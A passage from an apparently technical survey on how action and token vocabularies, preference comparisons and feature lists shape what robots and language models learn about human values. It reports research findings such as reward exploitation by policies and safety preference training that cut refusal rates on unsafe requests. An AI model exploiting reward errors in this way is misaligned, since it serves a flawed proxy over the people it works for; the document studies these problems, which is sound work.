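2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, the method behind JPEG images, which describes each control's movement as a sum of slow and fast waves.
3. It multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds to a whole number, so most of them become zero.
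4. It lists these numbers with the slowest waves first, and compresses the list with byte-pair encoding.

With the new tokenization, a second of shirt folding takes 53 tokens on average. Models with the old tokens made no progress on shirt folding and table clearing, while models with the new ones learned both tasks.

The table of merges is the only part of FAST that comes from behaviour, and merging loses no information. Common movements take fewer tokens than rare ones, but both can still be expressed. Rounding does lose information, because it sets any wave smaller than 0.05 to zero. This might erase a quick, light tap to test whether a mug is hot, but the cause would be the tap's small size and speed, not its rarity.

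Such a vocabulary is a very weak safety constraint. Pertsch and colleagues trained a general version on about a million one-second recordings from many robots. It could encode the movements of robots missing from those recordings, and it at least halved the number of tokens. A vocabulary that can encode an unfamiliar robot's movements can also encode harmful movements that nobody demonstrated. Whether the robot makes them depends on the probabilities the model has learned.

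Newer tokenizers learn more of the process from data. *FASTer* (2025) learns a codebook together with the networks that encode and decode movements. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its codes to preserve the physical ordering of movements, so a slightly wrong code should do less harm. Learned decoders bring back the problem of different actions sharing a code. Pertsch and colleagues found that learned codes reconstructed coarse movements well but failed on tasks that needed fine control.

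### Noise as the action vocabulary

A decoder can also provide an action vocabulary without a list of actions. In Yu and colleagues' robot hand, described in the previous section, the noise was in effect the vocabulary, and the frozen base policy was the decoder. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea. Its base policy is a diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a movement. In this version, the same situation and noise always lead to the same movement.

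A robot arm that had learned from ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts before steering, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes with steering. A large pretrained model turned on a toaster in 5 of 20 attempts before steering and in 18 of 20 after it.

It is less clear how closely the steered robot's behaviour follows the demonstrators'. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the frozen policy matches the demonstrators' behaviour only when the noise comes from the standard Gaussian distribution used in training. Later they write that the policy outputs only actions like those in the data, whatever the noise. These statements can both be true if the first is about how often each action occurs and the second is about which actions can occur. The second still depends on the decoder handling unusual noise as reliably as ordinary noise.

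In high dimensions, a steering policy can easily choose unusual noise. The pretrained model plans 50 steps of 32 numbers each, so its noise has 1,600 components. The length of such a Gaussian vector is almost always between 38 and 42. A steering policy that chose a vector of length 10 or 100 would give the decoder an input unlike any in its training. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) describes the base policy as defining a "safe manifold" and gives the noise a spherical geometry, which should prevent this particular problem.

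But noise of the right length can still be unusual. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), Wagenmaker and colleagues' method fails on large models if the steering policy has to choose every component of the noise. They work around this by choosing a smaller vector and repeating it across the whole movement, a pattern that almost never occurs in independent random noise. The toaster result shows that a decoder can turn unusual noise into useful movements, but not that people would make those movements.

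Even with a perfect decoder, steering with the wrong reward can make a demonstrator's rare mistake routine, a weakness it shares with any support constraint. Wagenmaker and colleagues also warn that narrow data may leave too few "options" to improve on, and they have no way to tell in advance whether it will. With narrow data, many noise vectors lead to the same movement, so the vocabulary contains many duplicates. They use this redundancy to infer the value of untried noise from the movement it produces, which roughly halved the practice needed on one simulated task.

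### Grouping actions by their effects

All these vocabularies group actions by how similar the movements are. Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a skill should be defined by what it achieves. Their system has three stages.

In the first, an encoder φ assigns each recorded sequence of L actions to one of K codes. A second network, ψ, predicts the outcome from that code and the starting situation. Training both minimises

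‖x − ψ(φ(actions), s)‖²,

where x contains only the features that matter for the task, measured at the end of the sequence. In a maze, x is the robot's position. In a simulated kitchen, it is the state of the objects. In the second stage, a controller learns to turn a code and the current situation into individual actions by imitating the recordings. In the third, a policy learns which code to choose for a given goal.

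The table shows how often a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in a medium-sized maze with different kinds of code. In the last column, the recordings covered only short distances, so the robot had to join them.

| What the codes group by | Long recordings | Short recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a sequence on position | 72% | 60% |
| Effect of a sequence on the whole body | 27% | 20% |
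| Similarity of movements | 21% | 53% |
| Effect of a single action on position | 10% | 49% |

Kilic and colleagues also tested each of four learning methods on 30 tasks, with and without their codes. The codes gave significantly better results in 97 of the 120 comparisons and worse results in 3. Drops of more than one percentage point occurred only in tasks with short recordings, although the codes helped in many other such tasks.

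Grouping actions by effect keeps only the differences that show up in x. On a ward where x is the patient's pain an hour later, asking the patient before giving a pill has the same effect as giving it without asking, so the training objective doesn't reward assigning them different codes. Grouping by effect also ignores what happens during a sequence, because x describes only its end. If x is the robot's final position, walking around a sleeping cat and stepping on it can count as the same skill.

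The designer has in effect built the action vocabulary from an outcome vocabulary, so anything missing from the outcome vocabulary is also missing from the action vocabulary. Adding consent to the reward function later would not help, because the policy has no separate code for asking. Even with a reward function that ignores consent, the robot will probably still ask if its controller imitates nurses who nearly always did, as with the quantilizer's "give pill" label. In that case the vocabulary keeps the robot asking for consent but also prevents it from valuing consent, so the safety claim and the blind-spot claim are both true.

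A richer x would hide less, but the table shows that a poorly chosen x can hurt performance. When the codes had to predict the whole body, they mostly recorded details such as joint angles, and the robot reached its goal much less often. Kilic and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the features may be difficult for more complex tasks. When the robot sees through a camera, their system predicts the whole future image instead, so nobody has to choose features. It then preserves what is visible, but it would not preserve a spoken question.

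### Familiar actions in unfamiliar sequences

The safety claim depends on three assumptions. The first is that the demonstrations are mostly acceptable. This depends on the data, and the maze recordings full of crashes show that designers don't always have good demonstrations. The second is that the vocabulary contains little besides what people did. This is roughly true of most of these systems in situations like the recorded ones, apart from stray candidates, averaged actions and unusual noise, but it is false of FAST. The third is that the system can act only through the vocabulary. This holds by design in all of these systems, though when a decoder or controller produces the movement, the chosen entry doesn't fully determine what the robot does.

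Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because combinations of entries can cause harm, as with the run of maximum doses. A robot with 16 skills of ten actions each can combine them into about a trillion (16¹⁰) sequences of 100 actions, and no set of recordings covers more than a tiny fraction of these. Designers want robots to produce new combinations. In the kitchen tests of *Subwords as Skills*, the robot had to perform a sequence of subtasks that was not in the demonstrations, so it could succeed only by recombining what it had seen.

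In the recordings, picking up a kettle, swinging an arm to the left and tilting the wrist may all be harmless because people tilt the kettle only over a sink. If the robot's skills ignore the situation, it can also tilt the kettle over someone's lap. AQuaDem's candidate actions depend on the situation, so tilting might not be an option there. But the network proposes K candidates in every situation, including those that no demonstrator ever reached, where it can only extrapolate. An unfamiliar sequence of familiar actions can therefore lead the robot to a situation where the individual actions are unfamiliar too.

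Longer entries allow fewer new combinations. If each of the 16 skills lasted 50 actions, the robot could fill 100 actions in only 256 ways. A robot that runs such a skill open-loop also can't stop halfway when a child steps in front of it. A controller that uses new observations at every step, like the one Kilic and colleagues use, can react in time, but it has learned to stop for a child only if the recordings show people doing so.

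## Tokens and compared responses in language models

A robot whose skills don't include a pause can never pause, but a language model can spell any string if its vocabulary includes all 256 byte values, because computers store text as bytes. The model in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, has a vocabulary of bytes and special characters.

A language model may never write a sentence even if its vocabulary contains all the tokens needed. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 1 percent, the sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and will practically never be sampled. Raters usually compare responses sampled from a model, so they are unlikely to judge that sentence. What a language model learns about people's preferences therefore depends on which responses people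 compare, and perhaps also on how training divides the credit for a response among its parts.

### One comparison, three units

Suppose a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and prefers y⁺ to y⁻. The learner gives each response a score S, and training lowers

−log σ(S(y⁺) − S(y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

This is minus the logarithm of the probability that a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 would make that choice. The unit of learning determines how the learner computes S:

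| Unit | Score S of a response |
|---|---|
| Whole response | One reward for the complete text |
| Segment | The average of the rewards of its segments |
| Token | The sum over its tokens of β · log(π(token)/π_ref(token)) |

In the last row, π is the probability that the model in training gives a token after the preceding text, and π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, usually the same model before this training. β sets the scale. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this score to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the response, so DPO has the same loss whether one scores each token and adds the scores, or scores the whole response at once. *CTPD* (2026) relies on this to transfer preferences between models with different tokenizers, by adding up token rewards over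 matching stretches of text.

The average in the second row comes from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which warns that a badly chosen rule for combining rewards can bias what the model learns. Suppose a piece of advice for nurses has two segments, each with a reward of 2, and a second version adds a reminder to ask the patient first, with a reward of 1. The longer version has the higher sum, 5 to 4, but the lower average, 1.67 to 2. If raters prefer the longer version, a model that averages can still fit their choice by giving the reminder a reward above 2. The rule therefore matters most for responses unlike the ones people compared.

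### Longer actions in training

After a reward model scores a response, the training algorithm has to divide the credit among the tokens. The score arrives only at the end, so the first token of a 100-token response is 99 choices away from the reward. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shortens this distance by grouping tokens into macro actions. With five tokens in each group, the same response contains 20 decisions.

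The model still writes one token at a time, and the probability of a group is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Let ρ be the group's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than expected. Training maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which discourages large changes in a single update. With one token per group, this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm.

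On a summarisation task, a model with two billion parameters took 1,700 updates with macro actions to reach the reward that standard PPO reached after 3,700. Its final reward was also higher, at 1.41 against 0.84, and human judges preferred its summaries 74 percent of the time, though they compared only 50 pairs. Using groups of a fixed number of tokens led to higher reward than using groups that followed the grammar of the sentence. This suggests the benefit comes from having fewer decisions rather than from making each one a meaningful phrase.

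Yin and colleagues change the reward model as well. They start a new segment wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next token, since the rest of a word or set phrase is usually easy to predict. They then train a reward model on ordinary comparisons of whole responses, using the averaging rule above, and use its segment rewards in PPO. The table shows their results for a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with other language models as judges.

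| Unit | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | Characters per AlpacaEval response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.9% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Segments also did best with two other starting models, but with those models tokens beat whole responses on both benchmarks. The advantage of segments depends on normalising their rewards. The reward model was trained using averages of segment rewards, but PPO maximises their sum, so Yin and colleagues first subtract the mean reward expected at each position in the text and divide by the standard deviation. Without this step, the adjusted win rate fell from 31.1 to 19.6 percent.

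### Speed or different preferences

In the experiments by Chai and colleagues, both algorithms used a reward model trained on whole responses, so the unit of action cannot have changed which preferences the system inferred. It changed how fast the language model learned to earn reward and how much it earned. Treating the whole summary as one action earned the highest reward, but GPT-4 judged the summaries from five-token groups to be better overall. A unit that helps a model maximise its reward may therefore also help it exploit errors in that reward.

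Dividing a fixed total reward differently among tokens should affect only how fast the model learns. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits each sentence's reward among its tokens without changing the total, so every response keeps the same reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns, however, that a rare word split into more tokens gets a higher total KL penalty. Splitting alone need not have this effect. If a word becomes four times as likely, the penalty is log 4. If its two halves each become twice as likely, the penalty is log 2 + log 2, which is the same.

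Training a new reward model on a different unit could change the preferences it learns. Yin and colleagues checked this by using their segment model only to score whole responses. The adjusted win rate was 27.2 percent, almost the same as the 27.1 percent with an ordinary reward model. Most of the gain from segments therefore seems to come from delivering the reward in smaller pieces. But the check doesn't establish that the two models learned the same preferences, because reward models can get equal benchmark scores while disagreeing about many individual responses.

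*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports a larger gain in speed. Training with its token rewards took a quarter to a third as many steps to match the best accuracy reached by training on final outcomes, and it also improved models that had plateaued. But these rewards come from a model that scores intermediate steps, so they carry more information than final outcomes as well as applying to a smaller unit.

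There is little direct evidence on whether tokenization changes what a reward model learns. A clean test would train two reward models that differ only in their tokenizers on the same comparisons, then look for responses they rank differently. The closest evidence concerns other tasks. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that the tokenizer determines how much a model must work out in a single step. For example, if "347" is one token, the model has to work out all three digits at once. They found that differences in performance came from how the output was tokenized and hardly at all from how the input was. This result may not apply to reward models, which output a number instead of text.

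### When probability moves to a third response

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, so training can lower the loss while making both responses less likely, if the rejected one falls further. The lost probability has to go to responses that nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that the probability can go to a response with the opposite meaning.

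A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector and a hidden vector for the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

In this invented example with three tokens, the first number in each token's vector represents how affirmative the word is, and the second represents how moderate it is. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 1), so one step in that direction changes each token's score by the inner product of its vector with (1, 1). For simplicity, the token vectors stay fixed, although real training changes them too.

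| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 60% | 9.8% |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 30% | 0.7% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 89.5% |

"No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now about 15 times as likely, as the comparison required. But "Never" is the more emphatic refusal, so moving the model away from it also moves the model towards "Yes".

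Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to tokens that spell the same answer differently, such as "yes" in lower case.

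For longer responses, the theory suggests a measure of which comparisons are risky. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors at each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The measure, called the CHES score, is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

and it is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues sorted a set of comparisons by this score and trained models on groups of 512. The higher the group's score, the more the preferred responses lost probability. How similar the two texts looked, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, did not predict the loss.

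The most worrying result is that safety training can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had two models write pairs of responses to unsafe requests and trained each to prefer refusals. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs both responses were refusals. The training did not aim for more helpful answers, and no rater had preferred a harmful response to a refusal. Yet after training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4 percent of the training requests, down from 74.4, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8 percent, down from 80.5.

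Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores solved the problem and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked. But this filtering can make fine distinctions harder to learn. If two answers differ only in a line asking for the patient's consent, the model may represent them similarly, and the filter may then remove the clearest evidence that a rater cares about consent.

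### Scoring every token

A reward model must score any text it receives, including text no rater has seen. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten leading open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That came to about 256,000 answers for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

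Two models from the same developer gave different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalise such words themselves because they appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data.

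Other patterns had little to do with value. In eight of the ten models, more common words scored higher as answers to "the worst thing ever", even after allowing for how positive or negative the words were. Some answers, including "depends" and the invented word "sonder", scored high as both the best and the worst thing.

To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors choose between two items, drawn from about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors ordered about 65 percent of pairs the same way, and two models about 78 percent. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd,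 and the models 6,591st.

The visitors don't represent people in general. They also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, so the audit mainly shows how reward models extrapolate from longer responses. This extrapolation matters because reinforcement learning searches for the responses that score highest. When Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several words, many of the results were ungrammatical strings that raters would be unlikely to choose.

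In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of the differences to the language models that developers build reward models from. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma using the same comparisons and settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version favoured words about relationships. The original language models had the same leanings before any preference training.

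With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000, and even then Llama and Gemma both still differed from a third model, Qwen. A plausible explanation is that few comparisons bear on freedom versus love, so the starting model determines the answer. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization, because Llama and Gemma differ in their training data as well as their tokenizers.

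### Coverage and the KL penalty

As with the linear rewards discussed earlier, comparisons constrain a reward only where the compared responses lie. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how far a policy π departs from that region with a coverage coefficient,

C = the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) over the responses a that π produces,

where π_ref is the model that wrote the compared responses. If the learned reward has an average squared error of e on differences between those responses, its average error on differences between π's responses and the reference model's is at most √(C · e).

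Suppose e is 0.01 and rewards run from 0 to 1. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 50 percent has C = 2, so the error is at most 0.14. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.5 percent has C = 200, and the bound of 1.41 is uninformative because it exceeds the full range of rewards.

The KL penalty differs much less between the two policies than C does. It is ln 2, or 0.7, for the first policy and ln 200, or 5.3, for the second, which is less than eight times as large, although C is 100 times as large. Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which grows in direct proportion to C. Their method, χ²-preference optimization, changes one line of DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), and it also limits extreme values.

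They illustrate the effect with four responses. The learner knows that A is worth 0.5 and D is worth 0, and that one of B and C is worth 1 and the other 0. B and C are so rare that a set of 100 comparisons includes neither about 13 percent of the time. The data then can't show which of the two is worth 1, and the learner may settle on the wrong one. The table shows the best policy under each penalty in that case, with a penalty weight of 0.1.

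| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | KL penalty | KL and χ² penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 2.9% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

With only the KL penalty, the learner does worse than the model it started from. It also makes A and D, the only responses in the data, less likely than before, the same effect that Razin and colleagues found. At this weight, the KL penalty alone can let a response become about 22,000 times as likely as it was. Adding the χ² term limits the increase to a factor of roughly 11, much like a quantilizer's cap.

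A stronger KL penalty helps in this example, where doubling its weight cuts the share of C to 10 percent. But Huang and colleagues show that, with n comparisons, the KL weight has to stay above about 1/(2 ln n) to avoid the problem, and this limit falls very slowly as n grows. The weight on the combined penalty can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which lets the learner make much better use of its data. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no weight makes DPO perform well.

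Their guarantee is that the learner will do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. It assumes that raters choose as the Boltzmann model describes and that the language model can represent the right policy. They prove that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences that don't come from a single reward function. The extra caution also doesn't help the learner find a good response that nobody compared. In the table, B is the best response, and the safer penalty makes it less than a tenth as likely as it was in the reference model.

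## The concepts in which outcomes are valued

When the list leaves out a feature people care about, a learner attributes their behaviour to the features on the list, as with the owner's detour around the creaking boards. The learner can even mistake something people would rather avoid for something they want.

For example, nurses can give a pill straight away or spend two minutes asking the patient first. Asking is worth 1.79 to them and each minute lowers their reward by 0.2, so the reward for asking is 1.39 higher than for giving the pill straight away. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, they ask 80 percent of the time. If the learner's only feature is the time taken, the best fit to this behaviour is a reward of +0.69 per minute. The learner infers that nurses like being slow, and more data only strengthens this conclusion. A robot that maximised this reward would give every pill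 as slowly as it could and might never ask patients anything.

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) measure how much harm missing features can do. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of length 1. The teaching risk ρ is the length of that vector's component in the directions the learner cannot see. If the learner matches its teacher perfectly on the features it sees, the true reward it earns differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature totals.

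Their example has five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell, which is worth 0, so ρ is 1. The best demonstration goes to the right end and steps back and forth between the last two cells. Doing the same at the left end looks identical to the learner but is the worst possible behavior. The teacher can guarantee a better result with a worse demonstration that goes to the middle and steps back and forth between the third and fourth cells. The worst the learner can then do is step back and forth between the second and third.

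A designer could skip the feature list and learn rewards from raw descriptions of each situation. But according to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, this takes large amounts of varied data, and the learned reward generalises poorly to situations far from the demonstrations.

### What happens to values left off the list

An incomplete objective can do damage even if it weighs its own features correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, where a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's objective covers only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps raising the objective's value until it reaches the highest level that any feasible state allows.

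Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem shows that, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will end up below it if the minimum possible value of some unlisted attribute is low enough and moving the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. The second condition holds, for instance, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it takes.

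In an invented example, a ward has two attributes, pain relief x and patients' trust y, with x + y ≤ 2. True utility is (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ), but the robot's objective includes only pain relief.

| Pain relief | Trust | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.77 |
| 5 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 7 | −5 | −146 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective raises utility at first, which makes the problem easy to miss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same pattern for a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these they put in the objective, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

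The theorems assume that every attribute competes for the same resources. If a robot can preserve something without doing worse on its objective, it has no reason to destroy it.

### What a narrow action vocabulary can prevent

The theorems also assume that the robot can push its objective as high as any feasible state allows. A narrow action vocabulary can break this assumption. If the robot could not lower trust below −1, the ward would end up no worse than in the fourth row of the table. If its actions did not affect trust, there would be no loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the unlisted attributes stay fixed and the objective values the listed ones as the person does, every gain in the objective is also a gain for the person.

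Leaving a feature out of the outcome vocabulary does harm only through actions that affect that feature, so a reward function that is safe in a robot with few actions can be dangerous in one with many.

However, limiting each step may not be enough, because the vocabulary has to limit where the robot can end up. Nurses may often trade one unit of trust for one unit of pain relief, perhaps once on a busy night. A robot that learned this action from them could repeat it seven times, like the maximum doses, and reach the last row.

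As another safeguard, the person can change the objective as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the start, this is 1 for pain relief and 0.14 for trust, so pain relief alone is a good objective for the moment. When both attributes reach 1, their sensitivities are equal and the robot should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates to the objective keep increasing utility until the sensitivities are equal, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. But she needs to know which attributes matter, including those she left out of the objective.

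### How people picture the task

A learner with the right features can still infer the wrong values if it misjudges what the person believes. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, build on psychological research showing that people plan with a simplified picture of a task, called a construal. In their example, Alice would prefer to get coffee from a bakery in a courtyard. The only way in is through some buildings that she doesn't realise are unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner would infer that she prefers fast food.

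The peanut shopper failed to notice a product, whereas Alice is wrong about what her actions would do. Ordinary methods assume that she knows the transition function T, which gives the result of each action. The method of Rane and colleagues infers her reward function R together with the transition function T̃ that she has in mind:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃), where ζ is her recorded route.

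They also give an upper bound on how much performance can suffer if the learner ignores construals:

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max‖T − T̃‖₁,

where γ is again the discount, |R|max is the largest possible reward in size, and the last factor is the largest mismatch between the two transition functions. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound is 90 times the mismatch. Taking a door for a wall is a mismatch of 2, which makes the bound 180. But total discounted reward then lies between −10 and 10, so no loss can exceed 20. The formula shows that the risk can grow quickly, but it is uninformative about a case like Alice's.

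Their simulations are more informative. People walk through grids towards a pink or a yellow goal, past blocks that contain pale squares called notches. Anyone can walk through the notches, but some people don't notice them. Someone who prefers the pink goal but overlooks the notches sees a way to reach it in only one of three grids, so she goes to the yellow one in the other two.

A simplified calculation shows how a learner should interpret her choices. Suppose people who think they can reach both goals choose their favourite 88 percent of the time, and the learner starts with even odds on which goal she prefers and on whether she notices notches. If it assumes that she notices them, her three choices make it 88 percent confident that she prefers yellow. If it allows for the possibility that she doesn't, it becomes 81 percent confident that she prefers pink, because she may have thought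 she could reach only one goal in two of the grids. In the simulations, too, the learner that ignored construals was confidently wrong, and the one that inferred them was right.

Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people routes from four scenarios and asked which goal each walker preferred. In three of the scenarios, 98 or 99 percent answered correctly. In the difficult one, where the walker preferred pink but overlooked the notches, 70 percent did. Across the four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that inferred construals and at 0.757 with those of the ordinary learner.

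These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that walkers always pick their favourite goal if they think they can reach it, and that some don't pay attention to notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason this way when someone explains the possibility to them, but not how often they do so unprompted.

The researchers also told the learner which simplification to look for, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless possible ones. Each construal the learner allows gives it another way to explain a choice without attributing it to a preference. If the pink goal had been reachable only through notches in all three grids, three visits to yellow would reveal nothing about the preferences of someone who overlooked the notches.

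### When the world model changes

A machine's own model of the world can also change, and its goals may be defined in terms that the new model lacks. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all.

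De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. A table φ gives the probability φ(o | s) that new state s corresponds to old state o, and the value of s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o), where the sum runs over the old states.

To find φ, a program also looks for a second table that translates in the other direction. It translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. This should match what the new model predicts directly. The program does the same starting from the old model, and also compares the observations the two models predict for the agent. It adjusts both tables to minimize the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence.

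De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the search, with the resulting value of each of the five cells. The last column gives the values for an agent whose goal was instead the third cell.

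| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

These answers are sensible, but each new value is an average of old values, so no new state can be valued above the best old one or below the worst. If the new model included a kind of catastrophe that the old one lacked, the agent would give it the value of whichever familiar states it most resembled. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it is too slow for large ones.

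### Values that refer to a person's own world model

A version of this problem also arises for human values, even before a machine revises its model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that the things people value are mostly latent variables, which people infer rather than sense directly. Their eyes detect light, but they care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers they will never meet. They also want those strangers to actually be happy, even if they never find out.

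He imagines a machine that learns someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening out of view. She ranks those worlds low only if the pictures show mass graves, so the machine learns that she prefers genocides to be hidden. The evaluators who thought a robot hand was holding a ball made the same mistake on a much smaller scale.

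If the machine instead described its possible actions and asked her to rank them, she would have to predict their consequences, and some actions might not fit into her model of the world at all. Wentworth's example is how people in premodern times would have judged genetic engineering.

The machine will predict poorly if it plans with her model of the world, but if it plans with its own, some of what she values may have no counterpart there. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, while the machine's model contains no ghosts.

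Abram Demski, who named the problem in earlier posts, replied that researchers shouldn't impose a general method for matching one model to another. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to respond. Demski wants a machine to learn the responses that people would endorse on reflection. This is a good objection to de Blanc's method, which looks for the closest match regardless of what anyone would want. But Demski's proposal gives the machine more to learn, and ordinary behaviour contains little evidence about how people would revise their values after discoveries nobody has made yet.

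### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The problem would be smaller if different minds tended to form the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each has a concept such that, once you know its value, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. They prove that Bob is guaranteed to be able to compute Alice's concept from his own, whatever his is, if and only if Alice's can also be worked out from either part alone.

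In the second half of the proof, Bob could use X₁ itself as his concept, so Alice's concept must be computable from X₁. He could also use X₂, so hers must be computable from X₂ too. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

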